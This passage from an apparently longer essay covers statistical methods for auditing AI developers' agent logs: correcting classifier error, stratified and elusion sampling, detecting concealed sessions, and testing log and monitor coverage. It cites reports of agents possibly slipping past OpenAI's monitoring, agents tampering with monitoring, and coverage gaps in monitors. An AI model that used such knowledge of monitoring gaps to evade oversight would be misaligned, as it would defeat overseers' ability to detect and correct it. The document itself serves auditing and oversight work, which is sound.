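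Misclassified items from a large category can also outnumber the true members of a small one, such as high-level planning in OpenAI's token counts. If code made up 70% of tokens and a classifier mislabeled 1% of it as planning (both figures are invented), that error alone would add 0.7 percentage points to planning's measured share, possibly more than its true share.

*Catching One in Five* estimated the judge's sensitivity by counting whole patterns of error, but calculated the apparent rate by counting single turns of conversation, so it presents its corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude. For the same reason, an auditor who measures a classifier's error rates by session can't use those rates to correct a share of tokens.

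*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for misclassification more carefully. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of comments from reviews of 82 scientific papers and decided whether each pair made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. To calculate the margin of error, they repeatedly resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper resemble each other. An auditor of agent logs should resample whole sessions or researchers for the same reason.

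Lee and colleagues show that a classifier's error rates can be measured once and reused every month, even if the true share changes, provided that sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can change with the model whose work is being judged. A judge's quality can be summarised as Se + Sp − 1, which is the denominator of the correction. For one AI judge marking biology answers, this was 0.09 when the answers came from one model and 0.38 when they came from another. In one comparison, reusing error rates across models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

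The same could easily happen to a developer that replaces its agents. Suppose AI leads 20% of tasks in both July and August, but the new agents in August write more assertive summaries and the classifier's specificity drops from 90% to 85%. The apparent share rises to 30%. Correcting it with July's error rates gives 25%, so the developer reports an increase even though the true share stayed at 20%.

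### Letting a classifier read everything while people check a sample

In 1970 the statistician Aaron Tenenbein described double sampling, in which a cheap, fallible method classifies a large number of items and an expensive, accurate one classifies a random subsample. The subsample reveals how the cheap method errs, and the auditor uses this to correct the cheap method's total. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of reasoning to machine-learning predictions. Its confidence intervals need no assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, and they are narrower when the predictions are more accurate.

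The simplest version is a difference estimate, the same idea that auditors use for totals:

true share ≈ classifier's share of the whole log + average of (human label − classifier's label) in the subsample

Labels are 1 for "AI led" and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier labels every task, and 26% of them get a 1. The table of 1,000 tasks now compares the classifier's labels (rows) with the adjudicated human labels (columns). The classifier wrongly labeled 50 tasks 1 and another 50 tasks 0. These errors cancel, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 26%.

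In each of the 1,000 checks, the difference is +1, −1 or 0. It is nonzero in 10% of them, so its variance is 0.10, and the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.10/1,000) = ±2.0 percentage points

Human labels alone would have a margin of

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74/1,000) = ±2.7 percentage points

Without the classifier, people would have to read about 1,900 tasks to get down to ±2.0. The classifier saves nearly half of that work, which is worthwhile but much less than "AI read the whole log" might suggest.

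The errors rarely balance this evenly. In the opening example, 1,000 checks would on average find 80 tasks wrongly added and 20 wrongly left out. The correction is therefore −6 points, which gives an estimate of 20% with a margin of ±1.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction would have a margin of ±2.3 points even if the classifier had read every task. When people have checked a random sample of the same log, the difference estimate is usually better.

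A poor classifier can make the difference estimate worse than using no classifier. With a true share of 26% and balanced errors, this happens when the classifier and the human labels disagree on more than about 19% of tasks. A refinement called PPI++ mostly prevents this by multiplying the classifier's contribution by a weight, λ, which is chosen from the data and is near zero for a useless classifier. In the balanced example, the best weight is 0.74, which narrows the margin to about ±1.8. Tenenbein's estimator does equally well. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals kept close to their stated 95% coverage even with weak judges.

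For each report, these methods need new human checks of tasks drawn at random from the log that the report covers. The margins above also assume that the auditor drew the 1,000 tasks separately. If the tasks came in clusters with a design effect of 2, the ±2.0 margin would become ±2.8.

All the corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this explicitly and assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. For a label such as "AI leads", the corrected figure therefore estimates what the human readers would have concluded, after settling disagreements, if they had read every log, and it can't be more objective than the rule they applied.

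### Does reading everything make sampling unnecessary?

Checking every task removes the need for a sample when a script can settle the question, for example by adding up the hours. A classifier that reads every task also removes sampling risk, but it doesn't reduce the error from misclassification. In the opening example, it would report 26.0% with no sampling margin, and only the sample read by humans could show that the correct answer was 20%.

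Full coverage also creates false alarms to investigate. If a classifier checks a million sessions for a problem and wrongly flags 1% of the sessions without it, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. Most audit teams couldn't investigate every alarm, so they would have to sample them.

Audit regulators take a similar view of software that analyses a company's whole ledger. In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover what it calls technology-assisted analysis, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses software to pick out unusual items must consider whether those items are misstatements, or whether they indicate a weak control or a risk that the audit plan missed. The auditor must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside sources and passed on. Both duties still apply when the software has analysed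 every record. In Britain, the FRC reported in 2025 that the six largest firms had no formal way of measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

### How well do AI models label agents' work?

Several recent comparisons used records much like a developer's agent logs. *TraceML* (2026) is the closest match because it used models to label the intent behind each step that people and AI agents took in machine-learning development. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, GPT-5 judged whether agents that had failed a task admitted it or claimed success. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to mark activities such as planning and retrieval. Gao and colleagues tested a model on their categories of agent action.

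| Source | Items labelled by a person and a model | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceML* | 100 steps of machine-learning development | 81% | 0.68 |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 200 failed agent runs | 83.5% | 0.71 |
| Gao and colleagues | 20 sentences about agents' actions | Not given | 0.74 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | 56 steps from 8 agent runs | Not given | 0.22 for planning, 0.43 for retrieval |

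The first three results are respectable, but they wouldn't save an auditor much reading. If a classifier for "AI leads" agreed with people on only 81% of tasks, a difference estimate would be barely more precise than one based on the human labels alone. A yes-or-no label might be easier than the six categories *TraceML* used.

The last row is more worrying because the errors ran in one direction. The person found planning in 11 of the 56 steps, and the model found it in 22. The sample is tiny, with one human reader and eight runs, but a classifier that finds twice as much planning as a person does would also tend to find more leadership.

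Part of the disagreement comes from the categories rather than the models. In Gao and colleagues' test, the kappa on broad categories was 0.87 between the two people and 0.74 between the model and one of them. On finer categories, the kappas were 0.72 and 0.71. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, when the AI judge answered yes or no, it matched the human verdict in 93% of the cases where all five people had agreed. Its performance fell as the people disagreed more. A classifier will probably be least reliable on the tasks that people would also disagree about.

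An auditor should test a classifier on each label separately. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared models with human coders before using models to label 17,930 turns of conversation between people and an AI agent. One model failed on only two labels, both of which required deciding whether an idea had come from the person or the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 passed on both, and on one it matched the agreed human answers better than the human coders had matched each other. Deciding where an idea came from is very similar to deciding who led, so these results are encouraging for using strong models to judge who led, but they also give auditors reason to be wary of cheap models.

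*No Free Labels* (2025) examined AI judgements of 1,200 answers and found that judges struggled with questions they couldn't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. They did better when given a correct answer written by a person. In a research log, a model may likewise misjudge who made the crucial choice in an experiment that it couldn't have designed. The auditor could give the model a short account of the experiment by a researcher who knows the field.

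### When a developer's model rates its own work

Anthropic had Claude rate how much of the company's research Claude leads. Such ratings could be biased if AI judges favor models from their own family, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used an AI judge from the same company as one of the four models being assessed, without telling it which model had produced each item. The judge's net error was almost the same on that model's items (−0.041) as on the others (−0.039). However, AI judges tend to give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' capability.

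Hiding the model's name is sensible but less effective in a research log, because nearly every agent in Anthropic's records is presumably a Claude model, so the rater would know whose work it was judging. Some of the records may also be Claude's own accounts of what it did. If an agent writes in its summary that it found the cause of a fault, but the researcher had suggested that cause in an unrecorded conversation, even an impartial rater would credit the agent.

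Running the same model again does little to expose such errors. Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging the scores of several AI judges from different companies consistently beat asking one judge repeatedly. Anthropic's models in particular gave very similar judgements, so a second Claude model would be a weak check on the first. A developer may refuse to send its research logs to a competitor, but it could run another company's open-weight model on its own machines.

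People can share a model's errors too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a human software engineer, who couldn't see the models' answers, looked through 40 runs for the decisive mistake. The researchers compared both readers' answers with estimates of the agent's chance of success at each step. Both readers raised few false alarms about successful runs, but they usually pointed to a step where the agent's chances had already fallen or weren't changing. Of the 30 failed runs, Claude found no mistake in 11 and picked a step within the decisive stretch in only one.

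The danger grows if the human checkers work with the model's help, for instance by reading its summary of a session before opening the log. In the earlier example, the classifier reports 26% when the truth is 20%. Independent readers would find all its errors and bring the estimate down to 20%. If readers who have seen its labels first notice only half of the errors, the correction is only 3 points and the auditor reports 23%. The estimate also looks more precise, because the readers disagree with the classifier less often and the margin shrinks from ±1.9 to ±1.4 points, but the true share is outside the interval.

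To guard against misclassification, the auditor needs readers who work from the original log without AI summaries and who don't rely on the developer's model to judge what happened. A measure that requires no labelling also helps. *TraceML* concluded that AI agents rarely stop to diagnose a problem, but this finding rested heavily on model-generated labels. *TraceML* therefore also counted edits that explicitly fixed an error, which made up 11.1% of the steps taken by people and 1.5% of those taken by OpenAI's Codex agent. For "AI leads", an auditor could count how often researchers rejected or redirected an agent's plan, and check whether those counts fall as the reported share of "AI leads" rises.

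## Can a sample find rare or concealed activity?

Simple random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If agents tamper with their monitoring in 1 in 50,000 log entries, an auditor has to read about 150,000 entries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At a minute per entry, that takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Concealed activity is even harder to find, because the auditor may read an entry that contains it and notice nothing wrong.

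The 150,000 comes from the formula for a clean sample. In discovery sampling, auditors choose a sample size that gives a stated chance of finding at least one example of something serious. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, close to the rate at which Anthropic's controls blocked agents' decisions, samples of the usual size have very little chance of finding one.

| Entries read | Chance of seeing at least one case |
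|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 6% |
| 30,000 | 45% |
| 150,000 | 95% |

If only one session in a log of a million is bad, the chance of drawing it equals the share of the log that the auditor reads. The auditor would have to read 950,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Reading more where trouble is likely

Rare events are usually spread unevenly through a log. For example, tampering with monitoring is more likely in sessions where an agent handled passwords or changed system settings. A script can put those sessions in a separate stratum, and the auditor can read a much larger share of them than of the others.

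In this invented example, a log has a million sessions, and 10,000 of them look suspicious by that rule. Unknown to the auditor, 60 of the suspicious sessions and 100 of the others contain an unauthorised action. A simple random sample of 3,000 sessions would miss all 160 about 62% of the time. The auditor instead divides the 3,000 as follows.

| Stratum | Sessions | Sessions read | Chance of selection | Weight |
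|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 990 |

On average, the suspicious part of this sample contains 12 bad sessions, so the auditor is almost certain to find some. The raw count exaggerates how common they are, and the weights correct for that. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952, divides each result by its chance of selection:

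estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summing over the sessions in the sample

Here yᵢ is 1 for a bad session and 0 for any other, and πᵢ is the session's chance of selection. A bad session adds 1/πᵢ to the estimate if the auditor draws it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1, whichever stratum it is in. The PCAOB rule for financial audits has the same effect, because auditors project the errors in each group separately and then add the projections.

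Across repeated samples, the estimate averages out to the true total of 160, but hardly any single sample gives a figure near it. In about 90% of samples, the 1,000 ordinary sessions include none of the 100 bad ones, and the estimate is about 60. In most of the rest, they include exactly one, which adds 990 and raises the estimate to about 1,050.

If the auditor finds one bad ordinary session, that session supplies 94% of the estimate. If the reader misjudged it, the total drops from 1,050 to 60, so a second reader should check it. The auditor should not drop it as a fluke, because the estimator is unbiased only if results like this one are kept. The auditor should also publish the range. At 95% confidence, one bad session in 1,000 is consistent with anything from 25 to about 5,500 bad sessions in the ordinary stratum. The auditor can also have a script search the whole log for the account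 or command found in that session.

Finding no bad sessions in the ordinary stratum isn't strong evidence that it contains few, either. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives an upper limit for such designs by dividing the acceptable risk among the strata, computing a limit for each, and adding the limits. With 12 bad sessions in the suspicious sample, none in the ordinary one and the 5% risk split equally, the limits are about 105 and 3,645. They add up to 3,750, and 97% of that comes from the stratum where the auditor found nothing. A simple random sample of 3,000 with no bad sessions would have given a limit of about 1,000. Oversampling suspicious sessions is better for finding examples, but it can be worse than simple random sampling for showing that few exist.

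The PCAOB expects auditors to individually examine items for which no sampling risk is acceptable. If a single unauthorised change to the monitoring system would be too serious to risk missing, the auditor should read all 10,000 suspicious sessions and sample only from the rest.

### Sampling what the filter did not flag

A developer may already run a filter over its logs, such as an AI monitor that flags worrying transcripts for people to read. Checking the flagged transcripts shows how many of the alarms were false, but not how many cases the filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by imagining two logs with identical flagged items, where the unflagged items are all harmless in one log and all bad in the other. An auditor who reads only flagged items can't tell the two logs apart, so no valid upper limit on the number of missed cases can be lower than the total number of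 unflagged items.

Lawyers have long had the same difficulty. In American lawsuits, each side must search its records for documents relevant to the other side's requests, and large companies do this with keywords or with software that learns from reviewers' decisions. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) calls the documents that a keyword search leaves out the "null set". In an elusion test, somebody reads a random sample of the null set and counts the relevant documents.

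Suppose a developer's filter leaves 50 million transcripts unflagged, and an auditor reads 3,000 of them and finds none that the filter should have caught. The 95% upper limit on the share of missed cases is 0.1%, which still allows 50,000 of them. If the filter caught 6,000 genuine cases, it could have caught as few as 11% of the total (6,000 of 56,000). To show that it catches at least 90%, the auditor would have to rule out more than 667 missed cases, which means reading about 225,000 transcripts without finding one.

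A single hit among the 3,000 would raise the best estimate of missed cases from zero to nearly 17,000 and the limit to about 79,000. Readers' mistakes also raise the limit, as in any test for deviations. If readers recognise only 80% of true cases, the limit with no hits is about 62,000 missed cases.

A cleverer way of choosing what to read can't save much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a minimum for any method, including one that picks each item in the light of the last and reads every flagged item for free. Let N₀ be the number of unflagged items and m the number of missed cases the auditor wants to rule out. Let δ be the risk of wrongly passing a filter that missed that many, and β the risk of failing one that missed none. When the filter has missed nothing, the auditor must read, on average, at least

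(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

unflagged items. With both risks at 5%, ruling out 100 or more missed cases among 50 million takes at least 450,000 transcripts. A simple random sample needs about 1.5 million, so even a perfect method could cut the work by only about two-thirds. The proof requires a guarantee that holds wherever the missed cases are. An auditor who is prepared to assume that they are all in a suspicious stratum can read far less, but the conclusion is then only as good as the assumption.

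An elusion test, which samples only the unflagged items, reduces the sample size most when the filter flags a large share of the items. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, a filter leaves 70% of a collection unflagged, and sampling 300 items from that part gives the same limit as sampling 431 from the whole. A filter that flags one agent decision in thousands leaves almost everything unflagged, so an elusion test needs practically as many items as a random sample of the whole log.

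The developer must also freeze the filter before anyone opens the sample. If the developer then uses the missed cases to improve the filter, as it should, the auditor needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

### How elusion tests have worked in court

ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains why lawyers like elusion tests, which sample the discarded documents to estimate what share of them is relevant. That share is easy to estimate and understand. When relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection contains too few of them to measure what share the search found. Judges have ordered elusion tests. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* discusses an order by Judge Johnston, who saw random sampling as a way for lawyers to learn how much their keywords had missed.

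One test took place in a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL over fans worn around the neck. According to the ruling on FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two that it should have handed over. That projects to about 490 missed documents, with a 95% upper limit of roughly 1,550. Whether 490 is too many depends on what those documents contain, and the two in the sample are the only evidence of that.

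The sample size was probably deliberate. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to an "odd fixation" on that number. That margin is sensible for a share near 50%, but two percent of 50 million transcripts is a million cases. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, conclude that samples of 385 or even 2,400 "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

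A more damaging criticism is that elusion tests often cover only one of the places where cases get lost. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes how the law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on opioid marketing. In one, 24 people worked with software that learned from their decisions. An elusion test of the documents the software had set aside suggested that this review had found 100% of the relevant material. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified the documents, and the estimate fell to 64%. The reviewers had seen many of the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, so the elusion test didn't cover them.

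The 64% is a rough estimate. The expert found only 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. The expert also later changed ten verdicts from irrelevant to relevant after reading an AI model's reasoning. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a gap of 36 points.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, uses a hypothetical case to show how large the effect can be. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and never see another 4 million. An elusion test, which samples only the unseen documents, suggests that the review found 76% of the relevant ones. Sampling all three groups reveals that 300,000 of the documents marked irrelevant are relevant, and the estimate falls to 37%. Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers and so has an interest in making companies search harder, but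 he also cites a 2024 comparison on real documents, in which elusion tests overstated the share found by 16 to 36 percentage points in the instances he lists.

Some courts have accepted the criticism. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the judge in a case about insulin prices rejected the defendant's plan for a narrower elusion test and ordered a sample from the full set of documents. The matter is still far from settled. In July 2026, the parties to another lawsuit told the court in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that they still disagreed about how to validate such a search.

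An auditor of agent logs should sample three groups separately: transcripts that the monitor never flagged, those that were flagged but dismissed on review, and those that a reviewer confirmed. Grossman and Cormack point out that losses at successive stages multiply. If the monitor flags 80% of real cases, a second model passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them, the process catches 51% of real cases. An auditor who ran an elusion test on the never-flagged transcripts alone would estimate about 72%, because out of 100 real cases they would compare the 51 confirmed with the 20 never flagged and miss the 29 lost at the later stages.

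### When somebody wants the record to look right

So far we have assumed that an auditor who draws a bad session will recognize it, but an auditor can still miss activity that someone has concealed. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud, distinguishes fraud from error by intent and states that procedures that catch errors may fail to catch fraud. Someone who commits fraud usually tries to hide it, for example by forging an approval, withholding evidence or agreeing on a false explanation with colleagues. The standard also notes that auditors aren't trained to authenticate documents.

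Let p be the share of sessions that hide something and c the chance that a reader who opens one of them recognises it. The chance that a sample of n sessions exposes at least one is

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of sessions hide something and the auditor reads 300.

| Chance of recognising a concealed session | Chance that the sample exposes one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
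| 1% | 3% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the sample size n makes no difference. If a researcher relabels a forbidden training run as a routine test and changes every record the auditor will see, the session passes whether the auditor reads 300 sessions or all of them. The auditor needs a better test. Comparing each session with records the researcher couldn't alter might raise the chance of recognizing a forbidden run when its session is read from 1% to 50%. With 300 sessions, the chance of exposure would then rise from 3% to 78%. An auditor using the weaker test would have to read 15,000 sessions to do as well. The comparison can fail if whoever keeps the other records is colluding with the researcher.

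Unpredictable selection also makes it harder for people to hide things where they expect nobody to look. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* lists an element of unpredictability among the required responses to fraud risk, and AS 2401 suggests counting cash by surprise and observing stock on unexpected dates. A developer's staff can split a long run into short ones if they know that the auditor always reads sessions longer than ten hours, or wait until the audited week is over if they know that the audit covers the last week of each quarter. Drawing the dates and sessions at random, and copying the log without notice, removes both options. It also leaves less time to alter the records, though it doesn't help with a record that was false from the start.

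Finding a concealed session also means more than finding a mistake. The PCAOB says that discovering fraud ordinarily requires the auditor to consider wider implications than discovering an error does. If a session was misfiled by honest mistake, the auditor can project that error to the rest of the log, but a forged approval also casts doubt on the approvals that passed the test, so the sample's deviation rate is no longer a sound basis for an estimate.

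### Does a sample have to find every case?

Defenders of sampling can argue that it doesn't need to catch everything, because a practice common enough to distort a published figure leaves many examples, and finding one is enough to start an investigation. eDiscovery Science (2016) gives the lawyers' version of this argument, that "smoking guns tend to have friends". The table tests the argument on a log of a million sessions, of which the auditor reads 3,000.

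| Concealed sessions | Chance of exposing one if readers recognise all of them | If readers recognise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The reply works well for figures such as Anthropic's 26%. Changing a share by one percentage point would require relabelling about 10,000 sessions, and the sample would probably expose at least one of them even if readers could detect only a tenth. The reply fails for a claim that something never happened, because a single session can make the claim false and the sample will almost certainly miss that session.

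Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a practice that continues. If a team hides 100 sessions a month and readers recognise every one they open, a monthly sample of 3,000 sessions has a 26% chance of exposing the team in any one month and a 97% chance over a year. If readers recognise only 10% of the hidden sessions they open, the chance over a year is about 30%.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of exposure. Someone who weighs the consequences will refrain if that chance multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the gain. Suppose reviewers recognise the practice in every affected session they sample. To deter a practice that affects 1,000 sessions, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain. For a single session, it has to be more than 300 times larger. Random inspection can therefore discourage a manager from relabelling thousands of sessions, but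 does little to discourage a researcher who has one session to hide.

The calculation also assumes that whoever hides the session knows about the audit and cares about the penalty. That is reasonable for a developer's staff but much less certain for its agents. A developer could test this assumption by telling some agents that an auditor will read a sample of their sessions, telling others nothing, and comparing their behavior.

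## Can a sample show that the logs are complete?

A sample drawn from a log can't show that the log is complete, because a session that nobody logged can't be selected. To find missing work, the auditor has to draw a sample from another record and look for those items in the log.

Financial auditors face the same limit. The PCAOB points out that asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books won't reveal debts the company never recorded. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, auditors who use information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them.

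### Two directions of testing

To check whether reported items are real, an auditor picks items from the report and looks for evidence of them, for example by picking a session from the agent log and looking for the job it launched. To check whether items are missing, the auditor draws a reverse sample, which means picking items from independent evidence and looking for them in the report. For example, the auditor could pick a job from the computing cluster's scheduler and look for its session in the log. An auditor who wants to rely on a total needs both tests, because a developer could leave out 10,000 sessions and still pass the first, or invent 10,000 and still pass the second.

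Some record systems allow tracing in only one direction. The AICPA mentions filing systems in which an auditor can trace a payment voucher to its purchase order but not the reverse. Similarly, an agent log may list the job number of everything a session launched, while the scheduler doesn't record session numbers. The auditor then has to match jobs to sessions by account and start time, which is slower and less certain.

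### Where could a reverse sample start?

OpenAI acknowledges that its measures of agent use miss some usage. It also published figures on chip allocation, experiments, code and spending on model output. It must therefore hold several kinds of records from which a reverse sample could start, though each kind has its own gaps.

| Independent record | What it lists | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
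| Job scheduler | Jobs that ran on the computing cluster | Sessions that launched no job, and work on laptops or other clouds |
| Accelerator use | How busy each AI chip was, minute by minute | Which agent was responsible, and chips outside the monitored network |
| Model-serving counts | Requests and tokens that the model servers handled | Copies of a model that ran elsewhere, for example inside a training run |
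| Billing | Payments to cloud providers and other AI companies | Work on the developer's own hardware, and extra use under a flat fee |
| Code repository | Saved code changes, with their authors and times | Planning, monitoring, and experiments whose code nobody saved |

Model-serving counts are probably the best starting point, because an agent can't take a step without calling a model. The scheduler is a good second choice for experiments that use a lot of compute. A code repository is much weaker, since abandoned work may leave no trace in it.

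Whichever record the auditor chooses also has to be reasonably complete. The AICPA suggests drawing the sample from a controlled source, such as a payments journal that the company has reconciled with its bank records. A scheduler's job list can be checked against chip counters in the same way. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, enough to supply 7.44 million GPU-hours in August. If the counters show that the chips were busy 90% of the time, they worked for about 6.7 million GPU-hours. If the jobs on the scheduler's list add up to 6.2 million, the developer has to explain the missing 500,000 or so.

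Election officials face the same problem in risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' results and cap the chance of missing a wrong outcome. Officials need a manifest, a list of how many ballots each batch contains, and can't simply take it from the voting machines they are checking. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, note that manifest errors about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the audit. In their model of large states with moderate margins, making the manifest takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time.

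Their solution is to start with a rough but trustworthy measure, such as the weight of each batch, which might give the number of ballots to within 10%. Officials use it to screen the machines' exact counts for gross errors, then count a random selection of batches by hand. An auditor of agent logs could similarly compare the scheduler's total for every machine with that machine's chip counters, then closely examine a random selection of machines.

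### An example: 1,000 jobs from the scheduler

In this invented example, a scheduler lists 200,000 jobs in August from accounts that agents use. The auditor draws 1,000 at random, looks for each in the agent log, and finds 940.

The estimated coverage is 940/1,000, or 94%. To find the lower limit, the auditor counts each missing job as a deviation and calculates the upper deviation limit with the binomial formula. With 60 deviations in 1,000 items, that limit is 7.4% at 95% confidence, so the log covers at least 92.6% of the jobs on the scheduler's list. An estimated 12,000 of the 200,000 jobs are missing from the log, with an upper limit of about 14,800.

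The auditor then investigates the 60 missing jobs. Some may not belong in an agent log, because a researcher started them by hand from the same account. If 20 were started by hand, coverage would be 940 out of 980, or 95.9%, with a lower limit of 94.7%. The developer has a reason to say that a missing job was a person's work, so the auditor should ask for evidence in each case.

If most of the 40 missing sessions came from a new tool that nobody had connected to the log, the developer can add that tool's records. Adding only the 40 sessions would make the sample look perfect but leave thousands of similar sessions out of the log. When a list is incomplete, AICPA advises drawing the sample from a new list or testing the omitted items separately.

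The share of jobs logged can also differ greatly from the share of GPU-hours logged. If the 940 logged jobs averaged 10 GPU-hours each and the 60 missing ones averaged 40, the log would hold 94% of the jobs but only about 80% of the GPU-hours. An auditor testing a total should therefore select jobs from the scheduler with probability proportional to their size.

For a classification, the auditor can calculate how much the missing items could change the result. Suppose AI led 26% of the tasks in a log that covers 94% of all tasks. If AI led none of the missing tasks, the true share is 24.4%, and if it led all of them, 30.4%. Neither extreme is likely, but a tool too new for the logging system could easily give agents more freedom than older tools did, so AI may have led a larger share of the missing tasks than of the logged ones.

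A careless matching rule can make coverage look better than it is. Fuller and colleagues found this problem in a method that picks a paper ballot at random, reads its printed number and looks up the matching electronic record. If several ballots carry the same number, they all lead to one record. Other electronic records can then contain false votes under numbers that appear on no ballot, and the audit will never check them. In an agent log, five jobs with the same number could all match a single entry, so four unlogged jobs would pass the test. The auditor should require a separate entry for each job's launch. Fuller and colleagues had to estimate duplication from a sample of ballots, but a script can check the whole scheduler list for repeated job numbers.

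An auditor can also test coverage by planting sessions. The auditor starts harmless agent sessions through each tool that researchers use, without telling the logging team, and later checks whether they all appear in the log. This works well for finding a broken connection between a tool and the log, but it can't find a tool that the auditor doesn't know about.

### What did outside testers find at OpenAI?

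Outside testers have tried to measure a related kind of coverage, the fraction of agents' activity that is monitored. For three weeks in July and August 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Estimating that fraction was one of the main aims, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026).

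*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports estimates that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex agents. At the start of the exercise that produced these estimates, monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had earlier put the unmonitored share of its coding-agent traffic at less than 0.1%. These percentages cover different traffic at different times, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but a coverage figure is of little use unless the developer says what it is a percentage of.

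Unmonitored activity may still be logged, since software can record a session that no monitor reads. But the same reverse sample can test either logging or monitoring coverage.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal Codex traffic and to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). By 18 November, it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. An auditor could test that claim by drawing internal requests involving tools at random from the model servers' list and looking for each one in the monitor's records. If the auditor drew 2,995 requests and found them all, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the monitor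 missed no more than 0.1% of such requests on the list.

### Can two incomplete records reveal what both missed?

In the scheduler example, the log covered 94% of the jobs on the scheduler's list. Estimating its coverage of all jobs, including those the scheduler also missed, requires capture–recapture, a method best known for counting wild animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

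In 1949 the statisticians C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming used the same reasoning to estimate how many births and deaths an official register in India had missed, by comparing it with a list from house-to-house visits. For an agent log, the formula is

estimated total = (sessions in the log × sessions in the other record) / sessions in both

Suppose the log lists 80,000 sessions and a second record lists 70,000, with 56,000 in both. The log contains 56,000 of the 70,000 sessions in the second record, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all sessions, the total is 80,000/0.80, or 100,000. The two records together list 94,000 different sessions, so about 6,000 are missing from both.

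The formula assumes that a session missing from one record is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. With computer records this is often false, because both can miss sessions from a new tool or an unusual machine. Suppose another 20,000 sessions ran on machines that neither record covered. The true total is now 120,000, but the three numbers in the formula do not change, so the estimate is still 100,000. The auditor would report that the log covers 80% of sessions when it covers only 67%.

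The estimate can be too low even if every session has some chance of appearing in each record. In the next illustration, half of 100,000 sessions used established tools and half used new tools. Each record covers 90% of the sessions that used established tools and 50% of those that used new tools.

| Tools | True sessions | In each record | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 50,000 | 45,000 | 40,500 | 50,000 |
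| New | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| Both kinds pooled | 100,000 | 70,000 | 53,000 | About 92,500 |

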